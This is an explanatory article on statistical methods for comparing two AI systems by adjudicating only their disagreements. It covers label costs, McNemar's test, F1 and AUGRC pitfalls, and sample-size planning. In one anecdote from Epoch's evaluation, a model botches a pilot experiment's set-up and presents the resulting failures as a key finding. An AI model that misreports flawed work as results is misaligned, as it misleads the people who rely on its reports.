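# Comparing AI systems by checking only the cases where they disagree

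## What is being compared, and why is checking answers expensive?

To compare two AI systems, evaluators usually run both on the same questions or tasks and count how often each is right. A system here means a model together with the instructions and tools its makers have built around it. Neither system is trained further during the comparison. The pool is the fixed set of test items that both systems have run on. Producing the outputs is normally cheaper than having someone find out which are right. A label is that person's verdict, either on the right answer to an item or on whether a given output is right.

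Labels cost almost nothing when an exam comes with an answer key or a program can test a piece of code in seconds. In these cases, an evaluator should label the whole pool of items and count the correct outputs. Labels become expensive when only a person with the right training can tell a good output from a bad one. If the budget covers 300 labels and the pool holds 2,000 items, the evaluator has to choose which 300 to check. One appealing option is to check only items on which the two systems gave different outputs. Such an item is called a disagreement, and labeling it is called adjudication.

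### What a label costs

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the progress of AI, tests models on jobs that its own staff do. In the October round, six models each attempted 11 tasks once, without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered five areas, ranging from graphic design to research design. The round produced 66 outputs, far fewer than the thousands of questions in many automated benchmarks. Yet Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, say the evaluation is more work than most standard benchmarks.

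One of their cases illustrates why. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget, the cap on how much text each could produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models can do. A grader who reads only the write-up could easily miss this, because the mistake is in the experiment's set-up. Catching it takes someone who knows how such experiments work and has time to go back through this one.

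Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. An evaluator who saw only the index would know that those two were ahead of the rest, but not that their work fell short of Epoch's standard.

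Grading a bigger pool can take far longer than this. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built for OpenAI from real work products in 44 occupations. Professionals in each occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work against each other, and a single comparison took over an hour on average. For the main results, each of seven models ran three times on each of 220 tasks, and three people graded each output, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, one model's comparisons would take one professional about a working year. The paper lists the expense among the benchmark's limitations.

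The contrast between the resources needed to produce an answer and those needed to check it is sharpest in mathematics. First Proof is a project that gives AI systems research problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published. In its October test, First Proof (2026) ran five systems on ten problems, and running GPT-6 Astra on all ten cost $36. Thirty expert reviewers then met at Carnegie Mellon University for two days to grade the solutions. If all thirty stayed for both days, that is 60 days of expert work for at most 50 solutions. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) page lists separate scores for correctness, exposition and the attribution of earlier work, so the reviewers had to judge more than whether each proof holds. Some systems cost much more to run than GPT-6 Astra. ProofCouncil, which combines several models, cost $1,888 for the same ten problems and got nine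 of them right, while GPT-6 Astra got seven.

Checking answers can be difficult because qualified people are hard to recruit, even when each check is quick. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked practising physicians to compare four AI systems' answers to real questions from other physicians. The median comparison took 127 seconds, and at that pace all 1,156 comparisons would take about 41 hours. Finding the physicians was the hard part. The study had 149 participants, each matched to questions from their own specialty, and only 620 of the 3,600 sampled questions received even one rating. The survey was sent out by OpenEvidence, the company whose tool ranked first, so the ranking should be treated with care, but this doesn't cast doubt on the difficulty of recruiting specialists.

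One expert per item is often too few, which raises the cost further. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their professionals agreed only 71% of the time, and in the physicians' study agreement was between 74% and 77%, depending on which quality they were rating. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed protocol for testing AI inside companies, therefore requires at least two graders for each task and a third to settle disagreements, and it calls expert time "the binding constraint".

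These cases are among the more expensive to check. But as Hong and colleagues point out, benchmarks often stick to tasks that are easy to grade, which is one reason high scores can be a poor guide to what a system can do in a real job. An evaluator who wants to know about real jobs will often have to pay for labels.

### Accuracy, bias and standard error

A system's accuracy is the share of items in the pool that it gets right. The accuracy gap is system A's accuracy minus system B's, so a positive gap means that A is more accurate. An evaluator with a label for every item could calculate both exactly by counting. An evaluator with fewer labels has to estimate them from the labelled items.

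Estimates can go wrong through bias or variance. If an evaluator repeated the whole procedure many times, choosing new items each time, the estimates would differ. Bias is the amount by which they would be wrong on average. Variance measures how widely they would scatter, and is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. Because variance is in squared percentage points, people usually quote its square root, the standard error, which is in percentage points. With a reasonably large sample, about 95% of the estimates lie within two standard errors of their average.

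The protocol in *EnterpriseVal* calls for roughly 196 graded units when a system passes about 85% of the time and the evaluator cares about a gap of 5 percentage points. With that many, the standard error is a little over 2.5 points, so the gap is about two standard errors. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels, here nearly 800, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. Detecting small differences between systems is therefore expensive even when each label costs little.

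Labeling more items does not by itself reduce bias. Suppose the pool is stored with the short questions first, and an evaluator labels items from the top until the budget runs out. If system B does well on short questions and badly on long ones, this procedure overestimates B's performance. Doubling the budget helps only to the extent that the evaluator reaches the long questions. The estimate may still look stable, because every evaluator who starts at the top gets the same inflated result.

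### Two systems and 2,000 questions

Suppose systems A and B have each answered the same 2,000 questions. Each question has exactly one right answer, so when the systems disagree, at most one of them is right. One label (the right answer) is enough to grade both systems on a question.

A program can find the disagreements without an expert by comparing the systems' answers. Here the answers differ on 300 of the 2,000 questions, so the disagreement rate *d*, the share of the pool on which the systems disagree, is 15%. This is all the evaluator knows before buying any labels. The table shows what labels on the disagreements would add.

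| Answers of A and B | Who is right | Items | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | Both or neither | 1,700 | 85% |
| Different | A alone | 150 | 7.5% |
| Different | B alone | 90 | 4.5% |
| Different | Neither | 60 | 3% |
| **All items** | | **2,000** | **100%** |

The row of 60 counts questions on which the systems disagree but are both wrong. If the right answer is 12 and A answers 12 while B answers 15, only A is right, and statisticians call the item a discordant pair. If A answers 14 and B answers 15, both are wrong, so the item doesn't change the difference between their scores. The example's 300 disagreements therefore include only 240 discordant pairs.

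How often both systems are wrong when they disagree depends on the kind of question. It never happens with yes-or-no questions, because one of two different answers must be right. It may happen often with questions that have many plausible wrong answers. The evaluator cannot pick out the 60 beforehand, since a disagreement alone doesn't show that both answers are wrong, so labeling these items uses the same budget as labeling the others.

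Two systems that give the same answer may both be wrong, and the table doesn't show how often that happens among the 1,700 cases in the top row.

### Three ways to spend 300 labels

Suppose that the evaluator can pay for 300 labels and wants to know which system is better, and by how much.

The textbook method is to label a random sample of the pool. Every item has the same chance of selection, so the evaluator's preferences don't affect which items are chosen, and the labels also give an estimate of each system's accuracy. But the systems agree on most of this pool, so about 255 of the 300 labels will go to questions on which A and B gave the same answer and about 45 to disagreements. Both systems will be wrong on about nine of those 45. With the split in the table, the standard error of the estimated accuracy gap is about 1.8 percentage points. Two evaluators using separate random samples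 could easily report gaps that differ by 2 or 3 points, and if the systems are close, they might name different winners.

The evaluator could instead label all the disagreements, since in this example there are 300 of them and 300 labels available. Chance then doesn't affect which disagreements are labeled, and the evaluator will find that A is right on 150 items, B on 90 and neither on 60. On these items A is right 50% of the time and B 30%, a difference of 20 points. But the evaluator chose the items by looking at the systems' own answers and has checked none of the other 1,700, so either percentage could be far from that system's accuracy on the whole pool. Someone used to random samples might well object that this kind of selection produces bias.

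In practice, many people choose items less formally, by reading through the outputs and checking whatever interests them, such as an odd answer, an alarming one, or one on a topic they know well. This can turn up informative outputs. A curious reader would stop at the botched pilot experiment at Epoch, for example, and a developer will learn more from it than from a dozen routine items. But for a comparison, it matters how the 300 items were chosen, and with this method nobody knows what chance each item had of being picked. Evaluators with different habits would pick different items. One who has worked with B for months may quickly spot B's usual mistakes but miss A's less familiar ones.

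A comparison is fair here if the way of choosing items favours neither system, so that the estimate of the accuracy gap is unbiased. To be useful, it also needs a standard error small enough, relative to the gap, for the evaluator to tell which system is more accurate. Which of these three ways of using 300 labels gives a fair comparison of A and B?

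## Why can the agreed cases be skipped without biasing the comparison?

Labeling all 300 disagreements gives a fair comparison of A and B. When both systems give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so the item doesn't affect the gap between their accuracies. The evaluator can therefore measure that gap without knowing how many of the 1,700 agreed items are right.

### How the agreed items cancel out

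Score each system 1 on an item it gets right and 0 on an item it gets wrong, so that its accuracy is its average score over the pool. Both systems ran on the same items, so the evaluator can subtract B's score from A's on each item first and add up afterwards:

accuracy gap = sum over all items of (A's score − B's score) / number of items

An item contributes +1 to the sum if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. When the outputs are identical and the same rule scores both, the contribution is 0, whatever the right answer is. In the example, 150 items contribute +1 and 90 contribute −1. The 60 disagreements on which both systems are wrong and the 1,700 agreed items all contribute 0. The gap is therefore (150 − 90) / 2,000, or 3 percentage points in A's favour.

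Choosing items by looking at the outputs doesn't bias the comparison, because the evaluator knows exactly what each omitted item would have added to the sum. By contrast, a survey about exercise that reaches only gym members is biased because the people it misses would have answered differently, and the researcher doesn't know by how much.

The evaluator can still get the accuracy gap wrong by dividing by the 300 labeled items instead of all 2,000. A is right 20 points more often than B on the labeled items, but reporting that as the overall gap would overstate it nearly seven times. Multiplying the 20 points by the 15% disagreement rate gives the correct gap of 3 points.

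The same correction works if the evaluator can label only some of the disagreements. Suppose the evaluator labels a random 100 of the 300 and finds A alone right on 52 and B alone right on 28. The difference is 24 points, so the estimated gap is 24 × 0.15 = 3.6 points. Another random 100 would give a slightly different figure, but the estimate is unbiased. Labeling all 300 gives the exact gap for this pool, whereas labeling 300 cases drawn at random from the whole pool left a standard error of 1.8 points. The evaluator still needs a significance test to judge whether A would also lead on new questions of the same kind.

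Medical researchers use the same arithmetic to compare diagnostic tests by what happens to patients afterwards. If both tests give a patient the same result, the treatment is the same whichever test the doctor follows. *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* (Hot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2021) shows that the difference in outcomes over all patients is therefore the difference among patients with conflicting results, multiplied by their share of the total. Some trials randomise only those patients. One drawback is that the doctors then know the patient's results conflict, which might change how they treat the patient. Graders who know that every item is in dispute might also become stricter than usual, so it is best not to tell them how the evaluator chose the items.

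The agreed cases cancel only if the same rule scores both outputs. But when people grade separately, one may pass an answer that another fails. If the evaluator had paid for labels on all 1,700 agreed items and graded each system's copy separately, these inconsistencies would have added noise to the gap between the systems' scores, and a grader who favoured one system would have added bias. Treating identical outputs as equally good removes both problems on the agreed items, though a biased grader can still skew the comparison on the disagreements.

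The argument does not require scores of 0 and 1. It works for any loss, meaning any number that measures how bad an output is, as long as the loss depends only on the output and the truth about the item. If the right value is 10 and both systems estimate 12, the squared error is 4 for each and the difference is zero. Under a graded loss, the 60 items on which both systems are wrong may affect the comparison, since an estimate of 12 is a smaller error than an estimate of 15. *Active Comparison of Prediction Models* (Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer, 2012) addresses the general problem of finding which of two models has the lower average loss without having to measure either one's loss precisely.

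### The gap without the accuracies

Labels on the disagreements alone barely narrow down each system's accuracy. The table shows four possibilities for the 1,700 agreed items, all consistent with everything the evaluator has seen.

| Agreed items that are right | A's accuracy | B's accuracy | A's errors | B's errors | A's errors ÷ B's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | 92.5% | 89.5% | 150 | 210 | 0.71 |
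| 1,600 | 87.5% | 84.5% | 250 | 310 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 57.5% | 54.5% | 850 | 910 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 7.5% | 4.5% | 1,850 | 1,910 | 0.97 |

The gap is 3 points in every row, and A always makes 60 fewer errors. But switching from B to A removes about a fifth of the errors if 1,600 agreed items are right, and only 7% if 1,000 are right. Someone deciding whether A is worth a higher price may care more about that proportion than about the gap. They may also want to know whether either system is good enough to use, which they can't learn from the disagreements alone.

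Two systems can give the same wrong answer, so their agreement alone doesn't put the evaluator in the top row. In its 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests, the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, warned against assuming that agreed results are correct. It knew of no valid way to estimate a test's accuracy by checking only the conflicting results. An evaluator who wants absolute figures has to check some agreed items too.

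I think the guidance goes a little too far when it adds that such checks show which test is right more often but not by how much.

 That holds for the ratio of their errors, but the difference in accuracy within the tested group follows exactly from the counts.

### Recall and the screening studies

Many evaluations ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether a message is spam or a scan shows cancer. An item is a positive if the true answer is yes. Recall is the share of positives that a system finds, and doctors call it sensitivity or the true-positive rate.

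Suppose 10,000 people take two screening tests, A and B. Among those who have the disease, 50 test positive on both, 30 on A alone and 10 on B alone. Checking only the people with conflicting results shows that A finds 20 more cases than B, so A has the higher recall. The difference in recall depends on how many people have the disease, including those whom both tests missed. If there are 100 cases, recall is 80% for A and 60% for B. If there are 160, recall is 50% for A and 37.5% for B.

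Checking the people who were positive on both tests as well gives the ratio of the two tests' recalls. A finds 80 cases and B finds 60, so A's recall is a third higher. This holds whatever the total number of cases, because the total divides both numbers and cancels out. The same method gives the ratio of the false-positive rates (the share of healthy people each test wrongly flags).

Screening researchers worked this out decades ago because their labels are often biopsies, which are invasive and expensive, and few doctors would order one for a person with no sign of disease. Schatzkin and colleagues showed in 1987 that relative sensitivity can be estimated without following up people who test negative (recounted in *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests*, van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, 2021). In *Comparing dichotomous screening tests*, Chock, Irwig and colleagues (1997) studied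 the design in which everyone takes both tests and only people positive on at least one get the reference test. When one test finds more disease but also gives more false positives, they proposed reporting the number of extra false positives per extra true positive. Both numbers come only from the cases where the tests disagree. If test A gives 100 more false positives than test B and 20 more true positives, the ratio is five. It would be about ten in a population where the disease is half as common, so the ratio from one population doesn't apply to another.

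PALMS, a large cervical screening study, shows how much this reduces checking. Its planners expected 0.8% of women to have the target condition, or about 200 cases among more than 25,500 participants. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* (2013) reports that only women with at least one positive test had a reference result, and that the researchers analysed ratios of true-positive and false-positive rates. They also reported absolute rates, because a woman negative on all three tests was very unlikely to have the disease. That assumption may be reasonable for three different tests and a rare condition, but it is much riskier for two AI systems that may miss the same cases.

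The ratio is only valid if both tests face the same number of cases. In the design of Alonzo and Kittelson (2006), in *A Novel Design for Estimating Relative Accuracy of Screening Tests*, chance decides which test a participant takes first, and only those who test positive go on to the other test and the reference test. Van de Ven and colleagues describe how this can fail. In IMPROVE, a Dutch trial of cervical screening,

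 women who had to let a health worker take the first sample dropped out more often than women who took their own. If the dropouts had skipped earlier screening and so had a higher risk, the two groups no longer contained the same share of cases, and the estimated ratio is biased. As van de Ven and colleagues point out, nobody can rule this out.

Two AI systems that answer the same pool are necessarily tested on the same positives. This may no longer be true if an evaluator drops items on which one system crashed or refused to answer. If B tends to crash on hard questions, leaving those questions out makes B look better than it is, so it is safer to count a crash as a wrong output.

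### Why F1 can change sides

Recall alone rewards a system that marks every case positive, so evaluators often combine it with precision, the share of the cases a system marks positive that really are. The usual combination is F1, which is twice the number of positives found, divided by the number of actual positives plus the number of cases marked positive. Labels for only the disagreements may not be enough to tell which system has the higher F1.

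Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, give an example with ten items. The systems disagree on three items, which the first labels positive and the second labels negative. Only one of the three is actually positive. Both systems label three other items positive and the remaining four negative. Suppose the evaluator also knows that four of the ten items are positive, and therefore that three of the agreed items are.

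If both systems said no to those three, the first system found one of the four positives and the second found none, so their F1 scores are 0.29 and 0. If both said yes to them, the first found all four positives but raised two false alarms, while the second found three and raised none. The scores are then 0.80 and 0.86, so the second system scores higher. In both cases, the second system is more accurate by one item and the first has a recall 25 points higher.

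F1 behaves differently because each system's score has its own divisor, which depends on how many cases that system labels positive. The first system labels six cases positive and the second labels three, so a positive that both find raises the second system's score by more. If both label the same number of cases positive, the divisors match and the disagreements are enough to determine which system scores higher. The next table applies the same reasoning to other measures.

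| What the evaluator wants to know | From disagreement labels alone | If the number of positives is also known |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | Exact size | Exact size |
| Gap in recall or false-positive rate | Which system leads | Exact size |
| Gap in balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of negatives correctly rejected) | Sometimes which system leads | Exact size |
| Gap in precision or F1 | Sometimes which system leads | Sometimes which system leads |
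| Each system's own accuracy | Only a range | Only a range |

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues compared 3,200 pairs of classifiers, on tasks such as predicting diabetes and detecting malware, to see how often the F1 ranking remains undecided after every disagreement is labeled. In the data they reserved for the main analysis, either classifier could still have led by 0.01 or more in about 21% of comparisons. Knowing the number of positives halved that share. With the best checking order they tried, settling the F1 ranking completely took an average of 121 labels from each pool of 500 items. About 55 of those labels went to disagreements, so settling F1 took roughly twice as many labels as checking the disagreements alone.

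### When confidence counts

Some systems answer only the questions they are confident about and pass the rest to a person. A good measure for them should penalise a confident error more than a hesitant one. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose one called AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk coverage curve. Suppose a system answers every item in the pool in order of confidence, from most to least. After each answer, its errors so far make up some share of the whole pool. AUGRC is the average of these shares, so lower is better, and an early error counts for more because it is included in more of them.

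Under this measure, agreed items no longer cancel. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) shows why with a pool of two items. Systems A and B give the same answers to both, but A is more confident about item 1 and B about item 2. An error on a system's more confident answer adds 3/8 to its AUGRC, because the share of wrong answers climbs from 0 to 1/2 over the first half of the run and stays there for the second half. An error on the less confident answer adds only 1/8, because the share stays at 0 until halfway. If only item 1 is wrong, A scores 3/8 and B scores 1/8, so B is better. If only item 2 is wrong, A is better. The two systems always have the same accuracy and never disagree, but the evaluator can't tell which is better without checking the agreed items.

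Both systems make the same error on an agreed item, but each multiplies it by a different weight, so the subtraction leaves the error times the difference in weights. The evaluator needs a label to know whether there was an error. A difference in speed or price doesn't cause this problem, because the evaluator can measure it without knowing which answers are right.

Kuboyama tested how much this matters in 108 comparisons on nine datasets, including breast cancer diagnosis and spam filtering. Each comparison involved four or eight small classifiers built from different subsets of the data's features. Kuboyama revealed the label of every item on which at least two classifiers disagreed, on average 21% of the pool. Those labels were enough to determine the most accurate classifier in all 108 comparisons, as the arithmetic guarantees. They were never enough to determine which classifier had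 the best AUGRC, because in every comparison Kuboyama could fill in the missing labels in two ways that produced different winners.

Kuboyama calls a set of labels a certificate if it determines the winner regardless of what the unread labels turn out to be. In the accuracy comparison of A and B, suppose the evaluator happens to label the 150 items on which only A is right, plus one on which both are wrong. Even if B is right on all 149 remaining disagreements, A still wins by one item, so these 151 labels are a certificate. But the evaluator can't know in advance which items those are. If they label the disagreements in random order, they would typically need about 250 labels before B could no longer catch up.

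For AUGRC, the smallest certificate averaged about 57% of the pool, and finding one took even more labels. The best strategy Kuboyama tried needed labels for about 80% of the pool before it could stop, and random order needed 95%. Kuboyama also derived a minimum number of labels that an evaluator can calculate from the systems' answers and confidence rankings alone, before buying any labels. A budget of 20% of the pool fell below this minimum in 96 of the 108 comparisons.

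In theory, if two systems give identical answers, their confidence rankings are unrelated, and their errors fall at random, then as the pool grows, the minimum calculated beforehand approaches a quarter of the items and the smallest certificate approaches half. Any strategy for finding a certificate has to read nearly all the items. These limits are a reference point rather than a forecast, because real confidence rankings are related and a useful one puts errors late.

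The clearest case against labeling only disagreements comes from Kuboyama's tests on image classifiers. Each test compared three ways of calculating one trained model's confidence on 10,000 images. One method uses the probability of the model's top answer, and another uses its lead over the runner-up. If the model gives its top two answers 60% and 39% on one image, and 55% and 23% on another, it is more confident about the first image by one method and about the second by the other. The model's answers are the same under all three methods, so the disagreement rate is zero. Picking the best method with certainty still required 68% to 91% of the labels. Accepting a choice that might be worse by up to 0.0005 in AUGRC lowered this to 50% to 67%.

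These figures are high partly because a certificate must hold for every possible set of missing labels, including very unlikely ones in which a system is wrong about most of its confident answers. An evaluator who accepts a small chance of picking the wrong system could estimate the difference in AUGRC from a random sample of the whole pool, probably with far fewer labels.

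## When is a difference found on the disagreements statistically reliable?

With all 300 disagreements labeled, A's 3-point lead on this pool is exact, which is enough when only performance on this pool matters. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are all published. A learner who can answer those questions will pass, regardless of how they would do on others.

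Usually, though, the pool stands in for questions that nobody has asked yet. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. A different draw of 2,000 might suit A more or less well, so A's lead could be luck. A significance test uses the counts of 150 and 90 to assess whether luck plausibly explains the lead. A significant result applies only to new questions of the same kind. It doesn't carry over if A saw the pool's questions in training or if users will ask about something else entirely.

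### A coin toss for every discordant pair

The psychologist Quinn McNemar published the standard test for this situation in 1947. Its null hypothesis is that the two systems are equally accurate in the population. If so, A and B are equally likely to be the correct one in each discordant pair (an item that only one of them gets right), as in a fair coin toss. The example has 240 such pairs. In 240 tosses, a fair coin gives 120 heads on average, with a standard deviation of half the square root of 240, or 7.7. A was correct in 150 pairs, 30 more than expected, or 3.9 standard deviations above the mean.

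McNemar's formula squares that last number. If *b* is the number of items that only A gets right and *c* the number that only B gets right, then

McNemar's statistic = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 60² / 240 = 15

Under the null hypothesis, and with a reasonable number of discordant pairs, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. It exceeds 3.84 5% of the time and 15 about once in 9,000 times, so the p-value (the probability of a split at least this lopsided if the systems are equally accurate) is about 0.0001. The exact form of the test avoids this approximation by adding up the probabilities of 150 or more heads in 240 fair coin tosses, then doubling the total because B could have been ahead instead. Here it gives nearly the same p-value.

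The formula doesn't use the concordant items, so the test result is the same whether both systems were right on 1,600 of them or on 1,000. The number of concordant items does affect the size of the accuracy gap. A split of 150 to 90 in a pool of 20,000 would also give a statistic of 15, but the gap would be 0.3 percentage points instead of 3.

The test also excludes the 60 disagreements on which both systems are wrong, which are easy to include by mistake. An evaluator who tests whether A is right on more than half of all 300 disagreements will find that it is right on 150, exactly half, and wrongly conclude that there is no difference.

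### Which version of the test to use

The exact form is stricter than its stated 5% threshold. The number of disagreements won by one system is a whole number, so the p-value moves in jumps and can rarely land on exactly 5%. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often each version finds a difference that doesn't exist when the target rate is 5%. They covered 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 items each.

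| Version | Average false-positive rate | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Chi-square with continuity correction (subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring) | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Mid-p (exact, but counts the observed split at half its probability) | 3.5% | 4.95% |

A test that gives so few false alarms misses more real differences. Fagerland and colleagues therefore recommend the mid-p version, or the plain chi-square if a slight excess over 5% is acceptable, and advise against the other two. The mid-p version did almost as well as a much more complicated test they tried that uses the concordant items.

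AI researchers still use the stricter versions. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) compares 19 models with the continuity correction, and *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact form. This objection doesn't affect the differences they report as significant, though the stricter versions may have missed others.

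With 240 discordant pairs and a clear lead, all four versions of the test agree, but they may disagree when the evidence is borderline, even in a large pool. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports such a case on HellaSwag, a benchmark of 10,042 items about everyday situations. Gemma-7B alone was right on 295 items and Llama-3-8B alone on 249, a gap of 0.46 percentage points. The chi-square version gives a p-value of 0.049 and the exact version 0.054. With a strict cutoff of 0.05, whether someone announces a winner could depend on which version their software uses. The evidence is equally weak either way, and reporting the gap with its margin of error would be more informative.

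Very small pools have the opposite problem, because no plausible result can be significant. In the First Proof test, for example, ProofCouncil scored nine out of ten and GPT-6 Astra scored seven. At most four problems can be discordant, three in ProofCouncil's favour and one in GPT-6 Astra's, and four flips of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time. The exact test can't give a p-value below 0.05 with fewer than six discordant pairs, since even a five-to-zero split has a p-value of 0.0625.

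### The margin of error

McNemar's test indicates whether A's lead could be luck, but not how big the lead might be on new questions. For that, the evaluator needs the standard error of the gap. Each item contributes +1, −1 or 0, and the average contribution is 0.03. The variance of the contributions is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. The square is 1 for each of the 240 discordant pairs and 0 for everything else, so

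variance = 240/2,000 − 0.03² = 0.12 − 0.0009 = 0.1191

standard error = √(0.1191 / 2,000) = 0.0077, or about 0.8 points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, which here gives a range of 1.5 to 4.5 points. The evaluator can be fairly confident that A is better, but much less confident that it is better by 3 points.

If the evaluator had used the 300 labels on a random sample of the pool, the same variance would be divided by 300 instead of 2,000. The standard error would be 2.0 points, and a measured gap of 3 points would have an interval from −0.9 to 6.9. The table compares the options for both purposes.

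| What the evaluator labels | Labels | Standard error for this pool | Standard error for new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | 300 | 1.8 points | 2.0 points |
| All disagreements | 300 | 0 | 0.8 points |
| The whole pool | 2,000 | 0 | 0.8 points |

The last two rows are identical because the two systems score the same on each of the 1,700 agreed items, whatever the labels are. The 0.8 points come from having only 2,000 questions, so extra labeling within the pool cannot reduce them. Labeling only some of the disagreements adds further error.

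### How many items and labels a comparison needs

An evaluator who is still planning the comparison can turn this calculation around. Power is the probability that a test will detect a gap of a given size if it exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. For a test at the 5% level,

items needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / gap²

The 1.96 is the number of standard errors a result must reach to be significant. The 0.84 raises the share of samples in which a true gap of the planned size reaches that threshold from half to 80%. For a gap of 3 points, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1191 / 0.0009, or about 1,040 items. The systems disagree on 15% of them, so the evaluator needs about 156 adjudications. Labeling random items instead would take 1,040 labels. Miller works through a similar case with a slightly smaller variance, gets 969, and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000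 questions.

Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a gap of 1 point at the same disagreement rate would take about 9,400 items and 1,400 adjudications. The example's pool of 2,000 items can detect gaps as small as about 2.2 points with 80% power.

Before buying any labels, the evaluator knows only the disagreement rate, which is an upper limit on the share of discordant pairs. Using 0.15 instead of 0.12 in the formula gives about 1,300 items and 195 adjudications, which is enough even if exactly one system is right on each disagreement. If a trial run on a few hundred items shows that the pool is too small, adding items is fairly cheap, because the evaluator pays for outputs on all of them but for labels on only 15%.

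### Why it helps if the systems are alike

The variance of a difference depends on how the two scores move together:

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

Suppose that both systems are right on 1,600 of the agreed items, which makes their accuracies 87.5% and 84.5%. If each system had been tested on a separate set of items, the covariance would be zero and the variance would be 0.109 + 0.131 = 0.240. Detecting a gap of 3 points would then take about 2,100 items for each system. On a shared pool, the variance is 0.119, because the systems tend to get the same items wrong. The correlation between their scores is about 0.5, which halves the number of items needed.

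Real models seem to be about this similar. Wang measured the noise in more than 100,000 comparisons between pairs of models and found that, on most benchmarks, the variance of the difference is close to the variance of a single model's score. If the two models' results were uncorrelated, it would be about twice that. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, the correlation reduces the smallest significant gap between two mid-range models from about 11 points to 8.

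Kotawala reached a similar figure by calculating how many items 40 comparisons of language models would need. The paired formula needed fewer items than the unpaired one in all 40, by a median factor of 2.15. The factor ranged from 1.33 to 5.39, and was close to 1 / (1 − correlation). (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but the sample-size formula that Miller gives is a paired one.)

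Calculating the variance doesn't require knowing the correlation between the systems, because the number of discordant pairs already reflects it. More correlated systems produce fewer discordant pairs, which lowers the variance. The correlation itself can't be calculated from labels on only the disagreements, because it also depends on how many of the agreed answers are right.

For a given gap between two systems, a higher agreement rate reduces both the number of items needed and the share of them that must be labeled. Suppose A still leads by 3 points, but the systems disagree on 7.5% of items instead of 15%, and only 6% of items are discordant. The number of items needed falls by half, to about 515. Only 7.5% of those need a label, so about 39 adjudications are enough, a quarter of the original 156. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) showed by simulation that McNemar's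 test becomes more powerful as the agreement rate rises, at a given gap and pool size. This makes the method particularly good for comparing two versions of the same system, although such versions are also likely to share errors that the comparison can't reveal.

Many sample-size calculators assume separate samples and report the number of items per system. Kotawala showed that multiplying this number by 1 minus the correlation gives about half the items a paired test needs when the gap is small. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, this method gives 515 items with three common tools, while the correct number is 1,028. Using the variance of the difference directly avoids the mistake.

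### Close rankings on public leaderboards

Many published rankings rest on gaps too small to be reliable given the benchmark's size. Kotawala calls a comparison unresolved if the benchmark has fewer items than the formula requires to detect the observed gap with 80% power. Pairwise comparisons of five small open models on four Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks gave 40 results, of which 11 were unresolved. These included all seven with a gap of 2 points or less, but none with a gap above 5. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 exam-style questions, four of the nine comparisons between adjacent models in the top ten were unresolved.

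A gap can be statistically significant but unresolved, because significance requires it to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero and resolution requires 2.8. The gap between the eighth and ninth models on MMLU-Pro, for example, is unresolved even though the exact test gives a p-value of 0.008. Resolving the HellaSwag pair would take 20,255 items, about twice the benchmark's 10,042. If the pair's true gap is 0.46 points, a new set of 10,042 similar items would give a significant result only about half the time.

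Kotawala acknowledges that, for a single pair, this measure is only the test statistic on another scale, so it adds no evidence beyond the p-value. Uncertainty in the observed gap also carries over to the measure. For one pair whose disagreements split 121 to 120, it estimates that 2.4 million items are needed, which only means that the benchmark can't separate the two systems. The measure is more useful for designing a benchmark, because it shows how large a gap the planned number of questions could detect.

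### Questions that come in groups

McNemar's test assumes that the discordant pairs are independent. Many pools break this assumption, for example by including a cluster of ten questions about the same document. If A misreads the document, it may get several of the questions wrong, so ten related questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the clusters tripled the standard error of a single model's score. On RACE-H, another reading test, the increase was only 10%.

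For a comparison, what counts is whether the *differences* between the systems run together within a cluster. The usual correction multiplies the number of items needed by

design effect = 1 + (average cluster size − 1) × correlation within clusters

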